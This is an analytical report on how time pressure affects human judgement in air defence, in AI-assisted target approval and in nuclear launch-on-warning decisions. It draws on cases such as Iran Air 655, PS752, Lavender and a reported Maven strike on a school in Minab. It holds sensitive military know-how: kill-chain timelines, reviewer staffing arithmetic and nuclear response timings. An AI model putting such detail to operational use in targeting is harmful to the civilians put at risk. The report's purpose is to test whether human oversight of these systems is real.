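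The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft at the same time. Its captain decided that the aircraft was no threat because of its course past his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of any radar signal from it and previous experience. Two of his crew took it for a pilgrim flight. But the Sides wasn't fighting gunboats, and the airliner wasn't heading straight for it. The comparison suggests that the battle and the apparent threat, as well as time pressure, affected the Vincennes crew's judgement, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

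### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, two days into the main fighting in Iraq, the crew of a Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a British Tornado began descending towards its base. The computer classed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew challenged it electronically and got no reply. They believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen.

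The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), four times the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues give for automatic mode. In the British account the crew launched the missile themselves, so it doesn't support the idea that they ran out of time to veto the computer's decision. But the RAF's board of inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

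The Army had instead trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered threats in general and gave little attention to false alarms or to the weapons Iraq had. The computer's criteria were just as general, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A descending Tornado fit those criteria.

Other safeguards had failed before the Tornado appeared. Its identification transponder had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the pilots didn't know about. A second, simpler set of identification codes might have helped, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and couldn't see the wider air picture. The board thought the battery's crew would have been more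 likely to recognise the track as friendly with a better picture.

The Register (2004) reported that two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The article gives no times for the engagement and doesn't describe the Patriot crew's display, so the case can't be used to estimate the effect of a deadline.

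### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops. It put its air defences on high alert for a counter-attack but left the airspace over Tehran open. At 06:12 local time, Flight 752 took off from the city's international airport with 176 people on board. At 06:13:56, the operator of a mobile SA-15 missile launcher west of the city detected it.

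The launcher's north alignment was off by 107 degrees, according to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020). The aircraft was south-east of the launcher and flying north-west, but the operator's display showed it in the south-west and flying north-east, as a missile from Iraq might. About 25 seconds after detecting the target, the operator tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message didn't get through. Twenty seconds later he fired without an answer, which the rules forbade. He fired again half a minute after that, when the first missile seemed to have failed.

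Iran's figures show 45 seconds between detection and the first launch, give or take 3 seconds, and the times in the later Iranian report are 43 seconds apart. An Iranian general told a press conference that the operator had ten seconds to decide, but the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reproduces a timeline more than four times as long. The general may have meant only the last part of the interval. Neither report includes an estimate of when it would have been too late to stop a real cruise missile, so the time available is unknown.

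Missile experts told the Canadian investigators that the alignment error would have changed the aircraft's apparent direction but not its speed or climb. The main screen typically shows every unidentified object as the same icon, regardless of size. The launcher's electronic identification system, if it had one, may have been unable to communicate with civilian transponders. A camera might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. The Government of Canada found no record of whether the operator used any of these checks.

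### Which errors more time could have caught

The errors in the three cases differ in how long they had existed when the crew fired.

| Error | How long it had existed | What a longer deadline could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655: "losing height" | 20 to 30 seconds | A glance at a console would have corrected it |
| Iran Air 655: "F-14" | About 4 minutes | Little, because a second check had already failed to remove the label |
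| Tornado: classed as a missile | About a minute | The computer would probably have reclassified it |
| Tornado: identification codes not loaded | Since before the engagement | Nothing during the engagement |
| Flight 752: classed as a cruise missile | About 45 seconds | The operator might have noticed the climb, if his display showed it |
| Flight 752: message not received | About 20 seconds | He could have tried again |
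| Flight 752: launcher misaligned | 80 minutes or more | Nothing, unless someone compared his display with another radar |

Lack of time is most plausibly to blame for the false altitude report and the Tornado's classification. In both cases, correct information was available or on its way, and the crew would probably have had it if they had waited a little longer. Most of the other errors could have been found before the countdown began. By Iran's account, the launcher went out of alignment when its crew moved it 100 metres at 04:54. Four airliners left the airport between then and Flight 752's departure, and a headquarters comparing the launcher's picture with its own could have noticed that the launcher showed them in the wrong place. Iran also says the launcher was on standby until five minutes before the take-off, which the Canadian investigators found hard to believe on a night of high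 alert.

Time pressure was not the only possible cause of error in any of the three cases. Before 3 July, US intelligence had warned the Vincennes of a possible attack over the holiday weekend, and its captain knew that an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on USS Stark the year before, when that ship failed to defend itself in time. Iran had told its air-defence units several times that cruise missiles were on the way. The Patriot and SA-15 crews had poor communications and fired at about three and six in the morning respectively, when tired people do badly at any task. Crist listed fatigue, combat and tension among the likely causes of the false altitude reports. With only three cases, and at least four causes present in most of them, nobody can work out how much each contributed.

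The Vincennes's internal organisation offers another explanation. The officer who coordinated air defence was inexperienced and had become little more than a console operator. The captain's main adviser had to talk to headquarters by radio while assessing the aircraft. The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*, a collection of declassified documents, includes a 1992 thesis that focuses on such organisational factors because recent studies had concentrated on stress. These problems also make time pressure more harmful, because a badly organised team needs longer to check a report.

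Investigators also choose shootdowns to study because they went wrong. Suppose that 90 percent of encounters in a tense area are rushed. Then about 90 percent of mistaken shootdowns would be rushed even if haste had no effect on judgement. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know how many rushed encounters ended well, and there were certainly many. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf in 1988, and the day before the shootdown USS Halsey warned off a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 without firing. But no one has published how much time crews had in each encounter, or how often they came close to firing. Studies of how leaders handled the 1914 crisis have the same weakness.

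A crew can also be too slow to shoot, as the Stark's was. Always waiting would be fatal against a real missile, but an analyst who looked only at the three mistaken shootdowns would conclude that crews should do so.

### Fast decisions by experts

Some psychologists doubt that short deadlines do much harm to experienced people's decisions. In the 1980s Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders about their hardest decisions and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, thought of a suitable response, imagined carrying it out and then acted. An expert who decides this way may need only seconds and may gain little from extra minutes.

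Studies of chess partly support this. In 1988 Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall compared tournament games with blitz games, in which players had an average of about six seconds a move. Strong players' moves were only slightly worse in blitz, while weaker players' moves were much worse. A later study by Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used many more games and found that even grandmasters blundered more often when they had less time. Skill therefore seems to reduce the errors caused by time pressure but not eliminate them.

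A chess player also finds out within a few moves whether a decision was bad. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about the value of intuition, set out two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have learned them through long practice with feedback. Air defence partly meets the first condition, since airliners mostly keep to corridors and climb steadily after take-off. It rarely meets the second, because crews, like the officers who judge nuclear warnings, may go through a whole career without a real attack. Exercises full of attackers also teach crews to expect unknown aircraft to be hostile.

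The people who made the mistakes in these cases were experienced. The captain's air-defence adviser had served on the Vincennes for five years and was fully qualified. The Ministry of Defence describes the Patriot crew as fully trained. The Government of Canada had unconfirmed information that the SA-15 operator may have trained others to use the system. Their experience made them quick to recognise an attack, but none had much practice at recognising an airliner, or a friendly jet with a broken transponder, that looked like an attack.

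Fogarty recommended changing exercises so that some target drones flew like airliners, with suitable transponder codes, close to simulated attackers. Crews would then get feedback on the aircraft they should spare. Researchers could also use such exercises to measure how often crews fire on the wrong aircraft as the time available shrinks.

### Adjusting peacetime measurements

Until such measurements exist, an analyst can adjust peacetime results in four steps:

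1. Measure crews with the time they would really have, and include friendly contacts that look hostile. Count late responses, missed attacks and friendly contacts called hostile separately, because the expectation of attack makes the last of these more common and may reduce the misses.
2. Double the median response time and keep the spread, σ, at least as large as the measured one.
3. Multiply the rate of wrong decisions by five. If the crew may believe that it is itself under attack, repeat the calculation with a rate of at least 25 percent.
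4. Combine the late and wrong responses with the formula for P(failure), and accept the system only if the result is tolerable.

Suppose an operator has 60 seconds to stop a mistaken launch. In peacetime tests, the median response time is 20 seconds with a σ of 0.6, and 2 percent of decisions are wrong.

| Assumption | Late | Wrong | Mistaken launches not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime test | 3% | 2% | 5% |
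| Crisis, error rate multiplied by five | 25% | 10% | 32% |
| Crisis, crew believes it is under attack | 25% | 25% | 44% |

The numbers in this rule have a very weak basis. The factor of five and the 25 percent come from the THERP handbook and rest largely on expert opinion. The handbook applies them to experienced reactor operators doing work that needs continuous judgement, using the factor of five for moderately high stress and the 25 percent for extremely high stress. Doubling the response time is an assumption, and no study has timed the same air-defence crews in peacetime and in a real attack. The rule may also count some of the strain twice, since a crew that hurries will make more mistakes but be late less often. The Vincennes, Patriot and SA-15 crews, for example, all fired before their time ran out.

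The rule is therefore better for testing a design than for predicting how often it will fail. If a system is acceptable with the peacetime figures but not with the crisis figures, its safety depends on people performing as well under attack as in training, which nobody has shown they can do.

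## Checking whether rapid approval of targets is real review

The crews of the Vincennes, the Patriot battery and the SA-15 launcher each had to judge whether one aircraft was a threat. A person who approves targets proposed by software has to work through a queue of them. Every strike needs his consent, but how much control that gives him depends on how fast the proposals arrive and what he can find out about each one.

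### How many seconds each proposal gets

If software sends one reviewer 80 proposals an hour, he has 3,600/80, or 45 seconds, for each. A ten-minute break every hour reduces this to 37.5 seconds. If one proposal in ten also needs a second look lasting three minutes, those eight take up 24 of the remaining 50 minutes, and the other 72 get about 22 seconds each. (The figures here are assumptions.)

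Even without breaks, he can't spend an average of 45 seconds on each proposal, because proposals don't arrive evenly and some checks take longer than others. The standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and exponentially distributed checking times gives the average wait before a check begins:

wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average checking time and ρ is s divided by the average gap between arrivals. With checks averaging 36 seconds, a proposal waits 2.4 minutes. With checks averaging 43 seconds, it waits about 15 minutes, and at 45 seconds the backlog grows without limit. A commander who wants prompt strikes will therefore press the reviewer to work well inside the 45 seconds.

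The arithmetic also works in reverse, to find how many reviewers a given standard of checking requires:

n = R × t / (3,600 × u)

where R is the number of proposals an hour, t the seconds a proper check takes and u the share of each hour that a reviewer spends working. If a proper check takes ten minutes and reviewers work 50 minutes in the hour, 80 proposals an hour need 16 reviewers, or 32 if two people check each target separately. One reviewer working alone could properly check five of the 80.

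### Evidence, authority and time

More time doesn't help a reviewer who has nothing to check the proposal against. On Democracy Now!, AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf described a case in which a language model mistranslated the Arabic for something like "payment" as "payload", which put people on a targeting list. Someone caught the mistake, but Khlaaf thinks operators under time pressure will often not double-check. A reviewer with only the English summary couldn't find this error even in an hour, but one who can open the original and read Arabic might find it in less than a minute.

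The evidence also has to be independent of the software. A reviewer who reads only the software's summary can be misled by it, just as a second operator can be misled by the same display. The reviewer needs a recent image, an intercepted message in the original language, or a report from a source the software didn't use.

The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. If he must prove that a target is harmless before he can reject it, doubtful targets will go ahead. He must also be able to refuse on legal or policy grounds, because confirming that a picture matches a set of coordinates doesn't establish whether the force could lawfully strike the target or whether it should. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how British targeting doctrine separates these two questions, giving the first to a legal adviser and the second to a policy adviser.

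Human Rights Watch (2026) has called for a moratorium until, among other conditions, the speed and scale of military systems stay within their users' cognitive capacities and life-and-death decisions are not effectively automated. Applying these conditions requires measuring how long it takes to check a target properly and comparing that with the time reviewers get.

### Telling a real check from a formality

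A low refusal rate is the easiest warning sign to find, but it means little until the analyst knows how often the software is wrong. If a share e of proposals is wrong and reviewers refuse a share r of all proposals, the share of errors they catch can't exceed r/e. With 10 percent of proposals wrong and 1 percent refused, reviewers catch at most a tenth of the errors, and fewer if some of the proposals they refuse are correct. A high refusal rate doesn't prove careful review either. Someone who refused one proposal in ten at random might look careful but would catch only about 10 percent of the errors.

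Planted errors can expose automation bias and directly measure the share of mistakes a reviewer catches. The evaluator has to block them from reaching a weapon and use enough of them to get a reliable estimate. A reviewer who catches all of 30 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At 80 proposals an hour, with one in 40 planted, it takes 15 hours to collect 30.

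Planting errors more often would speed up the test but overstate how well the reviewer catches errors in normal use. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. The planted errors should also resemble the ones the software makes. If the real danger is a database entry that was correct ten years ago but is now wrong, planting an obvious error, such as a hospital with a red cross on its roof, tests very little.

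The third measurement compares the time a reviewer spends on hard and easy cases. A reviewer who is investigating should take longer over a blurred image or conflicting reports than over a missile launcher in an open field. If he takes 12 seconds over both, he is probably applying a fixed routine. Computer logs can also show whether he opened the original evidence. Longer times on hard cases suggest that he is investigating but don't prove that he reached the right answer, so an evaluator needs the planted errors as well.

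### Experiments on machine advice

In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published an experiment in which 18 people chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One computer aid only organised the information, and three others recommended decisions with different amounts of detail. The aids were right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

When the aids were right, people decided faster than they did without them. When a generally reliable aid was wrong, people made more mistakes if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. With the less reliable aids, both kinds of help led to mistakes. Rovira and colleagues concluded that designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations should let users inspect the underlying data. They treated the task as time-critical and measured decision times, but they didn't vary the deadline,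 so their results don't show how much worse people would do with less time.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants looked at the wings and tail of an aircraft and said whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some recommendations came with an assurance that the adviser had been extensively tested, others with a warning that testing was still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random.

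On the easier trials with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 9.0 percent of the time, and the cadets did so 3.9 percent of the time. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the rates were about 18 and 8 percent when the advice was wrong. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that the AI's testing was extensive and 4.6 percent when told it was unfinished, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, meaning that their trust in the AI more closely matched its stated reliability.

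The two groups differed in skill as well as in trust. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

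Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45 percent figure is probably inflated, because the analysis seems to include trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 524 of these trials should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, which is nearly all of them.

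This experiment did impose a deadline of 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. But every participant had a deadline, and Kahn and colleagues don't separate the effect of the shorter limit from that of hiding parts of the aircraft. They also tested only one kind of automation bias, accepting wrong advice, and couldn't test whether people fail to act because the software raises no alert.

### The dispute over Lavender

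In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the person was a man, and approved dozens a day. The sources also said the army knew that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong. The Israeli military denied that a machine chose its targets. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

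Critics still cite Lavender as an example of automation bias. Just Security, a law and policy journal, refers to reports that operators often treated the system's recommendations as if they were human decisions. Kahn and colleagues disagree, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation and calling the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect". They argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. They make this point in a footnote and give no review times of their own, and nobody has published logs that would resolve the disagreement.

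Going by Abraham's figures, lack of time was probably not the whole problem. An officer who approves 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each spends only 20 minutes a day on approvals. If the account is accurate, either the officer had other work or his superiors saw no need for a longer check.

The confidence level can easily matter more than the review. Suppose software scores 100,000 people, 2,000 of them fighters. The scores of fighters and non-fighters follow bell curves with the same spread, and the fighters' average is three standard deviations higher (a d′ of 3 in signal detection theory). The table shows what happens as a commander lowers the score needed to put a person on the list. The numbers are invented and don't describe Lavender.

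| Threshold (standard deviations above the non-fighters' average) | People on the list | Wrongly listed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 640 | 23 | 4% |
| 3.0 | 1,132 | 132 | 12% |
| 2.5 | 1,992 | 609 | 31% |

Lowering the threshold from 3.0 to 2.5 adds 383 fighters and 477 other people to the list. If reviewers then caught half of the errors, about 300 would remain, more than twice as many as on the stricter list with no review. Checking that the person is a man would catch few of these errors, because most people such software could mistake for fighters are men. If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, the choice of threshold needs as much scrutiny as the officer's 20-second review.

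### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven is a platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. Summers reports that it ran Anthropic's Claude model during the war.

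The Pentagon presents Maven mainly as a way to save time. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces used AI to process large amounts of data but said that humans made the final targeting decisions (Newswav, *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war*). None of these statements includes how long a person spent on each target or how often anyone rejected one.

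The pace of the strikes doesn't show whether the targets were carefully reviewed either, because a large enough team could have kept up. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*. Checking each target for ten minutes would take 167 hours in total, which seven people working around the clock could cover in a day. A two-hour check would need 83 people. Planners could also have examined fixed targets such as bases and depots before the war began.

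Staff numbers therefore matter, and Maven's supporters count needing fewer staff as one of its benefits. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of the 2,000 did work that a computer can safely take over, such as moving data between systems. Even so, at equal output, each of the 20 handles a hundred times as many targets, and far fewer people see each one.

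The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No one has published how many of the 1,000 targets struck were among those suggested, and both figures are round, so their similarity does not show that reviewers approved almost every suggestion.

Interpreting a refusal rate also requires knowing the software's error rate, and the available figures are out of date. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures predate the system that the United States used in 2026, and they cover only object recognition, which is one part of choosing a target.

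### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. An unnamed US official told NPR that by 12 March a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation (Michigan Public, 2026).

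The building had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images showed that its use had changed. A *Washington Post* analysis of the images, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016 and an outdoor play area no later than 2017. The old record had therefore been wrong for about ten years when the missiles struck. A reviewer with only that record would have had no reason to object even after an hour, but might have noticed the playground within 45 seconds if given a recent image.

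The reports of how the old record survived come from unnamed officials. Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 18 September, in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the US reporting, adds that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. It also says some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

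Three sources gave CNN a different explanation, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". The two accounts imply different faults. If staff assumed the record was sound because Maven gave no warning, they showed the kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment couldn't test. If they saw warnings and went ahead, they trusted the software too little, or didn't have time or didn't want to act on the warnings. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different system from Maven, or to different people.

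Reports also disagree over whether to blame AI at all. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, cites sources who attribute the strike to human error and treats the early speculation about AI as wrong. In this and the later reports, people failed to correct an old record, so the accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg add that some of those people relied on software to find such mistakes.

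| Statement | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The building had visible features of a school years before the strike | Satellite images | Established |
| The United States carried out the strike | Preliminary US assessment, described by unnamed officials | Well supported; the US government had not publicly accepted blame by late September |
| An analyst's 2019 note didn't reach the main database | Unnamed US officials, in several news reports | Reported, with no document released |
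| Some staff relied on Maven to flag old data | Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's review | Allegation |
| Staff ignored alerts to re-verify old intelligence | Three unnamed sources | Allegation |
| Maven or Claude selected the school as a target | No public evidence | Not established |

In March, more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it, according to Common Dreams. In July, an Associated Press investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released its findings on the strike. Lawmakers demanded the release of those findings later that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

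On 16 September, two days before the Bloomberg investigation appeared, the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

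Calculations of review time generally support that warning, but none of the five witnesses represented the armed forces or Palantir. Maven's records may show when someone approved the Minab target, how long that person had the file open and whether the file contained an image taken after 2015. The Pentagon has published none of this information.

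## Timing a decision on a nuclear attack warning

When a US president is warned of incoming nuclear missiles, their flight time sets the deadline for a decision, whereas an officer who needs longer to check a target can usually delay the strike. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. One of the president's options is launch on warning, which means firing US missiles after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive.

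The deadline exists mainly because an attack could destroy the intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in their underground silos. Submarines at sea can fire their missiles later.

### From detection to launch

Bruce Blair trained as a launch officer for the Minuteman, an American ICBM, in the early 1970s and later became a leading critic of launch on warning. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), he lists the steps in the U.S. response to a Russian attack that would take about half an hour to arrive.

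| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials alert the president and try to reach his advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and his options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
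| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | He gives his order and proves his identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | The ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president therefore gets seven minutes to deliberate. About a dozen senior officials and commanders may join the call, but Blair reports that some fail to connect in time, in exercises and in real events. Those who connect only listen unless the president asks for their views.

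The timeline has no slack, since the last ICBM leaves at minute 27, just as the first warhead may arrive. If the missiles leave at a steady rate over five minutes, an order two minutes late would still launch three-fifths of them by then. American submarines don't begin firing until 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, so they lose nothing by the delay.

### Why estimates of the president's time differ

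Published estimates of the time left for the president to decide range from 2 or 3 minutes to nearly 10. The low figure comes from *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* by the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis. It is a best case for the time remaining after establishing that an attack is under way and ruling out a false alarm. Changing the assumptions in Blair's timeline one at a time can produce almost the whole range.

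| Assumption changed | President's share |
|---|---|
| None: he deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17 | 7 minutes |
| He starts thinking when the briefing starts, at minute 9 | 8 minutes |
| Carrying out the order takes 7 minutes instead of 10 | 10 minutes |
| He waits for radar confirmation, which comes at minute 15 | 2 minutes |

The 7 minutes for carrying out an order comes from a 1975 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. RAND estimated that Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision (National Security Archive, 2019). That figure may not allow for a salvo that takes five minutes to launch, so the estimate of 10 minutes for deliberation is probably too high.

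Whether the president waits for radar confirmation has the largest effect on how long he has to decide. In Blair's timeline, he may have only the satellite report when he starts to deliberate, and the radar reports arrive while he is thinking. If he waits for both before he starts, he may lose five of his seven minutes. A single figure for his decision time is therefore misleading without a description of the evidence he would have at the start.

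### A submarine-launched attack

A missile fired from a submarine off the American coast arrives much sooner. Blair gives no timeline for this case, but suppose the flight takes 12 minutes and every other step takes as long as in the timeline he does give. Carrying out the order takes 10 minutes, so the president would have to give it by minute 2, before the warning teams have reported their confidence. With RAND's 7 minutes, the deadline moves to minute 5, still well before his briefing.

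The president would have time left after a briefing that ends at minute 10 only if the flight lasted more than 20 minutes, or 17 with the faster procedure. Officials could shorten or skip the briefing, but he would then be choosing without knowing his options. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) similarly find in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that the time between confirmed detection of a submarine-launched missile and the last useful order can be effectively zero.

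Stealthy cruise missiles could leave even less time. Blair expects that sensors would probably miss them throughout their flight. If so, there would be no first signal from which to measure a response time.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

People have had to judge such warnings several times. At the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs the American warning system, officers call a missile display conference to assess a first sign of a launch. If the evidence seems serious, they call a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior commanders. A missile attack conference would bring in the president.

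On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command centres showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape that simulated one. On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and ICBMs, showed missiles in numbers that kept changing. A computer chip had failed in the equipment that sent NORAD's data to other centres, and the same fault caused another alarm three days later. On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several missiles launched from the United States.

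| Alarm | Time to judge it false | Evidence | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | About 6 minutes | Satellites and radars, checked directly, had detected no attack | Duty officers and commanders in a threat assessment conference |
| June 1980 | About 3 minutes | The sensors had detected nothing, and screens at different centres disagreed | Duty officers and commanders in a threat assessment conference |
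| September 1983 | About 5 minutes | No visual confirmation, and too few missiles for a plausible first strike | Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer |

All three durations are approximate, because the American ones come from press reports of the time and the Soviet one from Petrov's later recollections. In both American cases, officers could check the sensors directly instead of relying on the display.

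The times are short enough for a 30-minute flight, although not comfortably. Blair allows the warning teams three minutes between detection and their first report. An alarm that takes six minutes to resolve overruns this by three, and officials might already be calling the president. Six minutes is half of a 12-minute flight. Three quickly resolved alarms are also weak evidence of how often one might last 10 minutes, or how people would judge one during a war scare.

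Petrov often gets the credit for preventing a nuclear war. In *15 minutes to save the world*, *The Guardian*'s Julian Borger (2021) gives the familiar version, in which Petrov broke protocol because he had a gut feeling that the alert was a glitch. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) describes a more ordinary act, in which Petrov checked for visual confirmation, recognised the alarm as false and reported this to the command centre above him.

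Soviet procedure also put several steps between an alarm and a launch. The General Staff's duty officer would call the political and military leaders, who could issue a preliminary command. This enabled the launch system to carry an order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then wait for positive evidence of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If Petrov had reported the alarm as real, these safeguards would still have applied. But his superiors were under great strain that autumn, and nobody can know how they would have behaved.

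Mistakes can also occur further down the chain. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command sent a practice launch order as if it were real.

### How much a warning proves

Bayes' theorem shows how far a warning should change a person's belief that an attack is under way. If p is the probability of an attack before the alarm, d the probability that a sensor detects a real attack and f the probability that it reports one that isn't there, then

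P(attack given an alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that p is 1 in 100,000, d is 0.99 and f is 0.001, all for a single day. (These values are assumptions.) A sensor with these figures gives a false alarm about once in three years. When it reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real is

0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.00099999) = about 1 percent

The sensor detects 99 percent of attacks, but attacks are so rare that nearly all of its alarms are false. If a second, independent sensor also reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real rises to 91 percent, because both sensors give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days.

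In a crisis, the president has more reason to expect an attack. If he puts p at 1 in 100, an alarm from a single sensor raises the probability of attack to 91 percent. But this figure depends heavily on his estimate of p, and no instrument can measure p. If the true value is 1 in 1,000, the same alarm raises the probability to only 50 percent.

The content of an alarm matters too. Petrov's screen showed only a handful of missiles, and he later said that nobody would start a war with so few. Suppose 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with only a handful of missiles, and all false alarms show only a handful. With p at 1 in 100, the chance of attack after a single sensor reports a handful of missiles is 9 percent instead of 91 percent.

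The calculation for two sensors assumes that they fail independently. The 1979 training tape shows how this assumption can be wrong, because a simulated attack fed into the computers can make every sensor seem to agree. The next table gives the probability of an attack when both sensors report one, depending on how often a false alarm on the first also appears on the second.

| False alarms on the first sensor that also appear on the second | Attack probability, p = 1 in 100,000 | Attack probability, p = 1 in 100 |
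|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 9% | 99% |
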